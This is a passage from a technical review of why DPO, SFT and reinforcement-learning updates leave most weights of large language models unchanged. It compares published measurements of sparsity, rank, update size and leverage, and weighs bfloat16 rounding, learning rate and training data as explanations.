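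Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for that side effect by considering how one training step on a pair changes the log-probabilities of its two responses. The preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to the squared length of its own gradient minus that gradient's inner product with the dispreferred response's gradient, so it falls when the inner product is larger. If the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 5, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $4-5=-1$ and the dispreferred one's by $5-9=-4$. Both fall, but the log-odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one rise by 3.

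*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) proves a related result without assuming fixed gradients. When training steps are very small, a trained model's output is its starting output plus a weighted sum of its input's similarities to the training examples, with each similarity added up over the whole path of training. The argument about a few pairs and many prompts therefore doesn't depend on the linearization, although the similarities become harder to compute.

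The link between a prompt's similarity to the training pair and the change in its log-odds depends on plain gradient descent. In the earlier example, the training pair has feature $(3,1)$. A new prompt with $g=(1,-3)$ is at right angles to it, so their similarity is zero, and the L2 solution $(0.3,0.1)$ changes the new prompt's log-odds by $0.3-0.3=0$. The L-infinity solution $(1/4,1/4)$ changes them by $-0.5$, and the L1 solution $(1/3,0)$, which alters a single weight, changes them by $0.33$. All three solutions give the training pair a margin of 1, but only the L2 solution, which changes both weights by different amounts, leaves the new prompt's log-odds unchanged.

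## Released models before and after training

When researchers subtract one released checkpoint from the next, most of the weight differences are zero or very close to it, although neither the DPO loss nor the usual optimizer gives a reason to expect exact zeros. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of open models from Hugging Face, a public repository, from just before and just after a training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differed by no more than 0.00001.

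### Most weights keep their values

| Method | What it trains on | Model | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4 |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2 |
| SimPO | Preference pairs, without a reference model | Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 86.5 |
| ORPO | Preference pairs, starting from the pretrained model | Mistral 7B | 76.9 |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Eurus 7B | 96.0 |
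| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Llama-3-Base 8B | 81.2 |
| PPO | The model's own answers, scored by a reward model | Math-Shepherd 7B | 80.8 |
| GRPO | The model's own answers, compared in groups | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5 |
| GRPO | The model's own answers, compared in groups | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0 |
| PRIME | The model's own answers, with rewards for single steps | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0 |

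The two DPO models fall within the range of the other methods. PPO and GRPO use no preference pairs, so Sasaki and Sato's argument from shared tokens within a pair would not apply to them. Whatever keeps these weights from changing therefore can't be specific to the DPO loss.

Mukherjee and colleagues observe that training tends to leave a larger share of the weights unchanged in larger models of the same family. The larger Tülu model still had more changed weights, about 3.4 billion (4.8 per cent of 70 billion) against 1.5 billion in the 8B model, so a "small subnetwork" can have more parameters than many complete language models.

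The changed weights are also spread across the network. In the DPO model examined layer by layer, a similar share of weights stayed unchanged in nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix. The exception was the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations between the larger matrices and hardly changed.

SFT looks very different, leaving only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged in the same survey. The difference in loss may not explain this, because the two stages differ in nearly everything else as well. SFT usually starts from a pretrained model that has never seen the chat format, while DPO starts from the SFT model. Developers also choose different data, learning rates and training lengths for each stage, and do not always publish them. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to whether the training data are in-distribution.

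Subtraction also shows only the net change, so a weight that changed during training and then returned to its starting value counts as unchanged.

### A tolerance suited to bfloat16

These models store their weights in bfloat16, where the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.05 the gap is 0.00024, so a weight that changes at all changes by at least 24 times the tolerance. Near 0.0001 the gap is about 0.0000005, so a weight can move by 20 steps, or almost 10 per cent of its size, and still count as unchanged.

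For this reason Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They call a weight unchanged if

$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\times\max(|w|,|\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after training. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least 0.39 per cent, so only identical stored values pass. Zhu and colleagues warn that the fixed tolerance can err in either direction. Measured against identical stored values it can err in only one, because identical values always pass the fixed test too: it overstates the unchanged share.

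With the stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged in models trained with RLVR and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent in models trained with SFT. The difference between the two methods remains, though the RLVR figures start much lower than in the earlier survey. Five of the RLVR models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, and 36.3 to 53.8 per cent of their weights were unchanged. The two lowest figures came from the ProRL project, which trained for an unusually long time, over 3,000 steps in one documented run. Training length can't be the only influence, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps and 86 per cent of its weights still counted as unchanged under the looser test.

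Zhu and colleagues also examined where the changes fall within each matrix in the same five models. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one middle layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the changes fell independently in each model. The changes also formed stripes along certain rows and columns. The changes are therefore somewhat concentrated within matrices, and this concentration depends partly on the starting model, but the overlap between models is far from complete.

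Zhu and colleagues did not count unchanged weights in any DPO model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) did, again counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. By this measure, 76 per cent of the weights in Tülu 3 8B were unchanged, compared with 81.4 per cent under the fixed tolerance. The difference of about five points comes from weights that changed by less than 0.00001. Across five DPO models, the share of identical weights ranged from 26 to 79 per cent.

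Zephyr 7B, an early DPO model built on Mistral 7B, has the lowest figure, with 26 per cent of stored values identical. This conflicts with the earlier survey, in which Mukherjee and colleagues give Zephyr as a case of DPO with a dense update, with only 7.7 per cent of values unchanged. Identical values would also pass their looser test, so the two figures cannot describe the same pair of files. Mukherjee and colleagues may have compared Zephyr with pretrained Mistral, in which case their figure would also include changes from the SFT stage.

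### Full rank and low rank at once

A singular value decomposition gives each direction in a weight update a size, its singular value. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in Tülu 3 8B had on average 99.8 per cent of the highest possible rank after DPO. Models trained with KTO, GRPO and PRIME had 99.2 to 99.5 per cent. Other researchers describe similar updates as low-rank. Both descriptions can be correct because "rank" has at least three meanings here:

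- The numerical rank is the number of singular values above some tiny threshold.
- The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.
- The effective rank has several formulas; a simple one counts the directions needed to reach 90 per cent of the total squared size.

An update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix might have one singular value of 10, 99 of 4 and 900 of 1. All of them are above zero, so the update has a full numerical rank of 1,000. Their squares add up to $100+99\times16+900=2{,}584$, and dividing by the largest square, 100, gives a stable rank of 25.8. It takes at least 76 directions to account for half of the total, and 742 to account for 90 per cent.

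Numerical rank is the least useful of these measures because tiny errors can raise it. The matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ has rank one, but if rounding turns the 4 into 4.01, it has rank two. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) reports that training appeared to change the rank in one set of OLMo 2 weight matrices by as much as 1,439, because about 1,400 minute singular values had crossed the threshold for being counted. With a threshold of 0.001 or more, the change was at most 87. The 99.8 per cent for Tülu 3 therefore rules out an update of exactly low rank, as LoRA would produce, but it is compatible with a few strong directions and many weak ones.

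Qi and colleagues measured the stable rank in three model families that had separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. In the table below, relative size is the length of the update divided by the length of the weights before the update.

| Starting model | Stable rank, SFT | Stable rank, DPO | Relative size, SFT | Relative size, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 19.7 | 27.4 | 0.038 | 0.0070 |
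| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.7 | 24.0 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 156.4 | 20.4 | 0.073 | 0.0020 |

A stable rank of 20 to 27 is low for matrices with thousands of rows and columns. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random noise would have a stable rank of about 1,000, and the pretrained weights average between 109 and 184. At a stable rank of 24, the strongest direction holds one part in 24, or about 4 per cent, of the update's squared size, so no single direction dominates the DPO updates. The rest can be spread over far more than 24 directions. In the worked example, an update with a similar stable rank took 742 directions to reach the 90 per cent mark.

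DPO's update is not consistently more concentrated than SFT's either. It has the higher stable rank in two of the three families. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, found the same ordering in their own LoRA runs on Qwen3-4B, which capped the rank at 32. The effective rank averaged 24.5 for DPO, about 16 for SFT and 14.8 for an offline version of GRPO. But they trained DPO with a learning rate ten times smaller and on far fewer examples, so the loss may not explain the ordering.

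Results for GRPO vary more widely. In Qi and colleagues' collection, the updates of DeepScaleR, DeepSeekMath and a Nemotron reasoning model have stable ranks of 11.3, 18.3 and 18.6. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four tasks in turn, and the stable rank of the total update rose from 60 after the first task to 103 after the fourth. About 88 per cent of the weights stayed within 0.00001 of their old values throughout, so this large change in stable rank could not be detected by counting unchanged weights. For comparison, they trained with evolution strategies, which add up random perturbations weighted by their reward. Those updates had stable ranks of about 1,100, close to what pure noise would give.

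Two other GRPO results in Qi and colleagues' tables are probably errors. They report stable ranks of 193 and 202 and a relative size of about 0.08 for a web research agent and a reasoning model, which would mean GRPO changed these models as much as SFT does. They subtract Qwen3-8B-Base from the agent and Qwen3-14B from the reasoning model, but Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-8B as the agent's starting point and Qwen3-14B-Base as the reasoning model's. If their list is right, the subtraction mostly measures the difference between Qwen's pretrained models and their post-trained versions.

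Both groups also compared the singular values of the full weight matrices before and after training. Zhu and colleagues included one DPO model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that the singular values were nearly identical and the leading directions had barely rotated. Qi and colleagues found that, in an average matrix, DPO changed no singular value by more than about 0.03 per cent of the matrix's largest singular value. This is expected for such a small update, because no singular value can change by more than the update's largest singular value.

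Qi and colleagues then tested which part of the update improves performance. They separated the part that only rescales the pretrained singular values from the rest. DPO raised Qwen2.5-Math's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.5 to 49.7 per cent. The score was 49.8 without the rescaling part and 41.2 with that part alone. But the rescaling part held at most 1.1 per cent of the update's squared size in all 17 reinforcement learning and preference optimization updates they tested this way. Removing a random part of the same size also made little difference, so the test doesn't show that the rescaling directions are special.

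### How small the updates are

Shiromani reports relative sizes of 0.0004 to 0.0014 for five DPO updates. In OLMo 3, a fully documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, SFT moved the weights by 0.15 to 0.16, about 200 to 400 times as far as DPO.

For Zephyr, Shiromani reports 0.0014, while Qi and colleagues report 0.0070, although both name the same two checkpoints. Shiromani divides by the length of all the weights, whereas Qi and colleagues leave out the embeddings and layer normalization weights. Normalization weights are few but individually large, so leaving them out may explain much of the gap.

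In the Qwen model's main matrices, the relative size of 0.0003 means that the typical change is 0.03 per cent of the typical weight. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are at least 0.39 per cent apart, so a typical change to a typical weight would be rounded away when the developers saved the model. Zephyr's 0.7 per cent is above that spacing, and Zephyr has the lowest unchanged share of the five DPO models. Any method that changes the weights so little would leave many stored values unchanged, whatever its loss function. SFT usually changes them much more.

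### Leverage: the effect of a weight change on outputs

A tiny update can have a large effect if it points in the right direction. Shiromani measures this with a quantity called leverage, which compares an update with random updates of the same size.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before a training stage and $\Delta$ the update. Adding a fraction $\alpha$ of the update changes the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. Write $J_t\Delta$ for the change in the logits at position $t$ of some text, per unit of $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, the KL divergence between the moved model and the original at that position is

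$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)$$

where the variance runs over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities $p_t$. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent and their logits change by 0.1 and −0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005. If both logits rise by 0.1, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

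Averaging over all positions and dividing by the squared relative size of the update gives its effect per unit of weight change. Leverage $\rho$ is the ratio of this quantity to its average for random directions:

$$c(\Delta)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)}{(\|\Delta\|/\|\theta_0\|)^2},\qquad \rho=\frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})}$$

An update with a leverage of 1 has no more effect than noise of the same size. Shiromani computed leverage on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, conversations, mathematics and code.

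| Model and stage | Relative size | Identical weights (%) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | 0.162 | 1 | 5.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.00088 | 67 | 6,165 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, RLVR | 0.00108 | 61 | 665 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, DPO | 0.00038 | 79 | 3,304 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.00084 | 76 | 22,570 |
| Tülu 3 8B, RLVR | 0.00071 | 79 | 621 |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 0.00140 | 26 | 378 |
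| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.00085 | 48 | 1,452 |

Tülu 3's DPO and RLVR updates have almost the same size and share of identical weights, but their leverage differs by a factor of 36, which those two measures alone would not show.

High leverage doesn't mean that DPO changes a model more than SFT does. The effect on outputs is proportional to the leverage times the squared size. If random changes matter about equally at the two starting points, SFT moved the outputs of OLMo 3 Instruct roughly 30 times as far as DPO did, measured by KL divergence. (The formula is only rough for a change as large as 16 per cent.)

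Leverage also falls as an update grows, so comparing the released SFT and DPO models is misleading. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with both methods and compared them at the same relative size, 0.001, DPO had two to four times the leverage of SFT, not a thousand times. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run per setting, SFT had higher leverage at a relative size of 0.0005 (804 to 647), and DPO had higher leverage at 0.003 (227 to 79). Most of the gap between the released models therefore reflects the difference in the size of their updates.

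The training recipe explains much of the remaining difference. Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B twice and obtained leverages of 1,447 and 1,504, against 1,452 for the released model. A plainer DPO recipe from the same starting point reached only 237 to 311 at the same relative size. The gap came mainly from the released recipe's loss, which averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens instead of summing them, and its batches of 128 pairs instead of 8. The large difference between Zephyr and Tülu 3 may have similar causes, so treating any of these numbers as a property of DPO in general is unsafe.

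### Which weights changed explains little of the effect

In a further comparison directly relevant to sparsity, Shiromani kept the size of every weight change, including the zeros, and randomized only the signs. The real DPO update of Tülu 3 had 9,844 times the effect of this scrambled version. The ratio was 1,625 for OLMo 3 Instruct and 489 for Zephyr. The scrambled Tülu update changed the same weights by the same amounts as the real update, but was only about 2.3 times as effective as a completely random one. Almost all of the effect comes from how the changes combine across weights, which a map of changed and unchanged weights doesn't show.

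A substantial part of DPO's effect on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 1B comes from changes so small that bfloat16 only just records them. Shiromani removed every change of a single bfloat16 step from Tülu 3's DPO update. This raised the share of zeros from 76 to 92 per cent and reduced the update's relative size from 0.00084 to 0.00044, while its leverage fell only slightly, to 20,386. Multiplying leverage by squared size shows that the trimmed update keeps only about a quarter of the original effect on outputs. The same calculation gives a little over half for OLMo 2 1B.

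Across the released updates, the most affected tenth of token positions accounted for 43 to 77 per cent of the effect on outputs. But this range includes SFT and RLVR updates, and the effects of random updates are also uneven. At some OLMo 3 checkpoints, 1 per cent of positions accounted for 20 to 37 per cent of the random updates' effect.

Leverage is closer to behaviour than a count of weights is, but it is still an average over fixed text and does not measure whether answers became better, safer or merely different. Qi and colleagues' mathematics tests show that the size of an update can be a poor guide to performance. Relative to the weights, Zephyr's DPO update was about 23 times as large as the Qwen2.5-Math model's. The Qwen model gained six points on the five benchmarks, while Zephyr, whose developers trained it for general conversation, fell from 5.7 to 3.1 per cent.

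## Controlled runs that vary precision, step size and data

Released checkpoints cannot show why so many weights keep their values, because DPO and SFT stages usually differ in data, learning rate and length as well as loss. Several groups have tried to vary one of these factors at a time. Most of them used RLVR, so their results apply to DPO only if weights stay unchanged for the same reason in both methods.

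### How rounding hides a change

A bfloat16 number has seven fraction bits, which allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, these values are about 0.00012 apart. Software rounds to the nearest value, so a weight near 0.02 must move by more than half that spacing, about 0.00006, before its stored value changes.

Whether a change to a weight shows depends on the size of the steps and how consistently they point the same way. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 0.000003, typical of RLVR, our weight needs about 20 steps in one direction before the change shows. At 0.0000005, the peak rate in a DPO run by Mukherjee and colleagues on Tülu 3, it needs about 120. If the steps go up and down at random, the distance grows only with the square root of their number, so the weight typically needs about 400 steps at the higher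 rate and 15,000 at the lower.

These counts assume that the software adds up the small steps somewhere. Mixed-precision training does this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with a spacing of about 0.000000002 near 0.02, and rounding that copy to bfloat16 whenever the model processes text. Some developers save memory by dropping the master copy and updating the 16-bit weights directly. Then 0.02 minus 0.000003 rounds back to 0.02 at every step, so the weight never changes. Steps of that size can change only weights smaller than about 0.001, where the spacing is finer.

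In both cases, the unchanged weights have the same values before and after training in the 16-bit model that people use. It is still unclear whether the loss or the number format keeps them fixed.

### Training without the rounding

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*, a study of why fine-tuned models forget old skills. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct in bfloat16 and saw sparse updates. When they repeated the training in float32, the models performed identically, but the updates had no sparsity. This fits the earlier argument that Adam spreads change widely across the weights.

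Shenfeld and colleagues give no percentages for this test and do not name the task they repeated. Their learning rates for reinforcement learning, 0.00001 to 0.00005, were high. With a master copy, updates of that size would move a weight near 0.02 past the threshold within about seven steps, so the sparsity they saw in bfloat16 probably came from updating 16-bit weights directly.

Rounding also matters when there is a master copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step about 99 per cent of the gradient entries were nonzero, yet about 99 per cent of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value. A calculation from the sizes of the weights alone predicted that rounding would hide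 95 to 98 per cent of the changes.

That 99 per cent describes a single step, so it is not comparable with the unchanged shares of whole training stages, because hidden changes accumulate in the master copy and some eventually show. In one run, which used PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the weights showed no change at any of 21 checkpoints, and they described these weights as untouched. The gradient measurement still casts doubt on that description, since most of these weights probably moved too little to register.

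Zhu and colleagues kept the number format fixed and raised the learning rate in RLVR so that more changes would exceed the rounding threshold. Most of the sparsity disappeared, although they give no figures. Developers can't raise the rate freely, since GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs. At the learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable, rounding hides most changes.

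### Rounding under DPO itself

None of those tests used DPO, but Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) measured rounding under DPO in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, to find a low-compute way to choose learning rates. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with $\beta=0.1$ and paused at six points in the first 3,000 steps. At each point they held the weights, gradients and Adam's update directions fixed, and calculated which bfloat16 weights would change at each of 19 learning rates.

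The share of weights that changed grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levelled off. The same happened with SFT on Llama-3.2-1B. The result is strong evidence about DPO because only the step size varied. It also counts against cancellation between shared tokens as the explanation for the unchanged weights. If cancellation had made most of the proposed changes exactly zero, a higher learning rate could not have made them nonzero.

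Rounding also removes changes that matter. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each step's expected loss reduction that survived rounding, and this share also grew in proportion to the learning rate. If the changes lost to rounding had been unimportant, most of the reduction would have survived even at low rates. For SFT, they repeated the calculation with float16, another 16-bit format, which has three more bits for fractional digits. The curve levelled off at a learning rate about eight times lower, as expected from a spacing eight times finer.

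Their runs also suggest why DPO and SFT differ so much in released models. The learning rates below are those they used to train all 16 layers with a float32 master copy, and are at or close to the best in their search. I roughly estimated the step counts for a weight near 0.02, assuming each step is as large as the learning rate.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000038 | 0.00000017 |
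| Steps needed if all go the same way | 16 | 360 |
| Steps needed if they go up and down at random | 260 | 130,000 |
| Steps in one pass through the data | 10,000 | 7,600 |

A weight that drifts at random would usually show a change after the SFT run but not after the DPO run, because the DPO learning rate was about 23 times lower. This difference does not require a penalty on small changes. The DPO loss may partly explain why DPO works best at such a low rate. But the two runs also had different starting models, datasets and batch sizes, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the loss.

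Without a float32 master copy, the best learning rate for DPO was about 0.0000054, 32 times higher than with one. That rate is still too small to move a weight near 0.02, so training relied on changing weights smaller than about 0.002. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLVR, direct 16-bit updates and a float32 master copy reached similar peak rewards. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, performance differed little despite a large difference in which weights could move.

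### Different runs change many of the same weights

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but deny that it is the whole explanation. Their training software adds up small steps in float32, so a weight repeatedly pushed in the same direction should eventually change. They also argue that rounding alone cannot explain why five RLVR runs with different data changed many of the same weights, as described above for released models. In a run of their own, the rows and columns with the most changes after 240 steps still had the most after 1,200, although many more weights had changed.

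Mukherjee and colleagues found similar evidence for DPO. They trained pairs of models from the same starting checkpoint and measured how many of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in both, as a share of those changed in the first (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, both DPO | 60.5 | 36.7 |
| Preference data, both DPO | 26.7 | 14.6 |
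| Seed, data and method (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1 | 23.0 |

The overlap is well above chance in every row, including the one that compares DPO with a reinforcement learning method. So the set of changed weights depends partly on the starting model, not only on the loss or the data.

The chance figures assume, however, that every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding makes this false, because small weights have finer spacing. Suppose half the weights are small and each has a 60 per cent chance of showing a change, while the other half are large and each has a 10 per cent chance. Each run then changes 35 per cent of the weights. Two completely independent runs would share

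$$\frac{0.5\times0.6^2+0.5\times0.1^2}{0.35}=53\%$$

of their changed weights, against the 35 per cent that the usual baseline predicts. Rounding could therefore produce much of the observed overlap by itself, even with a master copy. A fair baseline would compare weights of similar size.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, the three-gate theory of RLVR. In this theory, each step can move the model only a limited distance, the movement tends to follow certain directions within that limit, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

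The limit comes from on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current answers. A step makes some of these answers more likely and others less so, but does not pull the model towards text from elsewhere. If the step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, its length is at most about

$$\|\Delta\theta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights along the directions of the update (technically, a lower bound on the Fisher information). For $K=0.0002$, a sensitivity of 4 allows a step of length 0.01, while a sensitivity of 100 allows only 0.002. The same change in outputs leaves room for a much larger weight change in insensitive directions.

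Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining determines which directions are sensitive, and that RLVR tends to update the insensitive ones. Rounding then hides the small changes elsewhere, so the update looks sparse. Measuring sensitivity directly would take too much computation in large reasoning models, so they use a stand-in, the "principal weights", which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix.

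In comparisons of SFT and RLVR across three model families or sizes, SFT rotated the leading singular directions of the weight matrices much further and changed the singular values more. In one comparison, on Qwen3-14B, the two models had similar mathematics scores. RLVR also changed fewer principal weights, and more weights with small values, than expected by chance.

These observations fit the theory, but most of them also fit a simpler explanation. SFT makes larger updates, and larger updates can rotate the singular directions further whatever the training method. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their changes. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights that changed mostly had small values, which is what rounding alone would produce. The inequality also limits how far a step can go in a sensitive direction, but it doesn't show that the step avoids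 that direction.

Zhu and colleagues altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In some layers, they rotated the attention value and output matrices so that the rotations cancelled, or shuffled the attention heads. They then trained the altered model with RLVR and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights causes the pattern.

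The test shows that the pattern depends on how the starting weights are arranged, but it does not separate sensitivity from size, because a rotation changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, rotating the pair (0.001, 0.02) by 45 degrees gives about (−0.013, 0.015). This removes the small weight and raises the change needed to alter the rounded value in the first position about eightfold, from 0.000004 to 0.00003. Shuffling heads moves weights to new positions, so it would reduce the overlap under almost any explanation. Comparing the float32 master copies, before rounding, would distinguish the explanations better.

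The limit on each step relies on on-policy training, but DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that updates to one DPO model and one SimPO model also avoid principal weights. Either another mechanism limits the steps in those models, or the pattern can occur without on-policy training.

### Does in-distribution data make updates sparse?

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to in-distribution data. They reason that learning from a response should require little change if the model already gives it high probability. They tested this by crossing type of data with type of loss.

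| Starting model or released model | Loss | Data | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT | The model's own correct answers | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT, repeated with fresh answers | The model's own correct answers | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | SFT | Out-of-distribution | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | DPO | Out-of-distribution | 6.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | Out-of-distribution | 7.7 |
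| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | In-distribution | 81.4 |

Taken at face value, this undermines any claim that DPO itself produces sparse updates. SFT gives sparse updates on one kind of data and DPO gives dense updates on the other, so the choice of loss appears not to matter.

But the comparison apparently did not hold the learning rate equal. Mukherjee and colleagues state no learning rates for these runs, and several rows are public checkpoints that other developers trained with their own recipes. A tenfold higher rate would cut the steps a weight near 0.02 needs from 120 to 12. The out-of-distribution DPO figures are uncertain for other reasons too. Zephyr's figure may include changes from the SFT stage, and Mukherjee and colleagues give it as 7.7 per cent in one place and 6.8 in another. They also report 6.8 per cent for both Llama runs.

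In one of their overlap experiments, however, the data that should be closer to what the model would write changed more of the weights. Starting from the Tülu 3 SFT model, DPO on the Tülu preference data left 63.3 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on mathematics answers from a different model, Eurus-2, left 85.4 per cent unchanged. A difference in the number of steps may explain this, since each run made one pass through its dataset and the datasets may have differed in size.

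The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because Adam rescales the gradients and smaller ones do not by themselves mean smaller steps. The data could still matter by affecting how consistent the steps are in direction. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee and colleagues) reports that the cosine similarity between each new gradient and Adam's running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RLVR. Steps that keep pointing the same way soon cross a rounding threshold, whereas steps in unrelated directions mostly cancel. The paper does not report this measurement for DPO, where it would be especially useful.

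In-distribution data isn't enough to make an update sparse. RLVR always trains on the model's own answers, yet its updates became dense when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. Sparsity in RLVR also doesn't depend on perfectly fresh answers. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained on answers up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5 per cent of the bfloat16 weights still stayed the same at each step.

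The source of the training data may affect how much a model's outputs change more than it affects how many weights change. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions, varying whether the model trained on its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong ones. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model than SFT and SimPO, which both used answers from elsewhere. SimPO's loss on preference pairs is close to DPO's.

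### KL penalties, clipping and longer training

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model and clips the gradient to a maximum length, both of which could keep weights in place. Removing these restraints made little difference when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They found 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with the restraints and 68.8 per cent without. Miahi and Belilovsky also left out the KL penalty and found that about 99 per cent of the weights kept their values at each step.

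This result does not settle what $\beta$ does in DPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO leaves the rest of the objective intact, but in DPO $\beta$ multiplies the margin and so affects how soon each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks. Testing its influence would require DPO runs with several values of $\beta$ and the same learning rate. The sparse updates of released SimPO models show only that training with a preference loss can leave most model weights unchanged even without a reference model.

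More training changes more weights, but slowly. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 80 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that a large part of the network would stay fixed however long training continued. Random drift would also produce a flattening curve, because a weight drifting at random typically needs four times as many steps to move twice as far. The curve alone therefore cannot show that the remaining weights would never change.

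### Plain gradient descent instead of Adam

The optimizer can alter the count even when the loss and data stay the same. In the Qwen3-8B runs described above, plain minibatch gradient descent (SGD) changed far fewer weights than AdamW, with similar scores. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-1.7B on three kinds of task:

| Task | Unchanged with AdamW (%) | Unchanged with SGD (%) |
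|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91.09 | 99.94 |
| Coding | 92.01 | 99.94 |
| Synthetic puzzles | 86.69 | 99.84 |

SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so the two were not compared at equal rates. Equal rates would mean little anyway, because the methods scale their steps so differently. SGD does not even out the steps as AdamW does, so a few weights with large gradients can cross the rounding threshold while the rest stay below it. The effective rank of the updates also fell, from about 88 to about 25 on the scale that Mukherjee and colleagues use.

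Mukherjee and colleagues tested GRPO and PPO with rewards that a program can check (RLVR), but did not test DPO. They expected SGD to work in RLVR partly because Adam's divisors varied much less between weights than in SFT, where the standard deviation was 22 times higher. These runs don't show whether DPO is closer to RLVR or SFT in this respect.

### How much the preference loss explains

The evidence from DPO consists of Chen and colleagues' runs, the overlap between runs with different seeds and data, the doubtful comparison of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and the one DPO model whose principal weights Zhu and colleagues checked. The tests of KL penalties, SGD and a higher learning rate used reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues do not report a separate float32 result for any preference loss.

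Even with that gap, the preference loss looks unlikely to be the direct cause of update sparsity. GRPO produces the same pattern without preference pairs, and under DPO the share of weights that visibly change at a step rises with the learning rate. The loss could still have an indirect effect. If it works best with very small steps, or if its gradients keep changing direction, rounding will erase more of its changes.

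None of these groups ran a direct test, which would start DPO and SFT from the same checkpoint, train SFT on the preferred responses from DPO's preference pairs, and use the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps for both. The test would also require saving the float32 master copies of the weights as well as the rounded weights. If DPO's update were still more concentrated than SFT's before rounding, the loss would be a plausible cause.

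## Training with few directions or few weights

In another kind of experiment, researchers alter the update itself. Some restrict training in advance, for instance to certain weights or to one direction per matrix. Others train without restrictions and then delete part of the update. Both then measure how much of the improvement remains.

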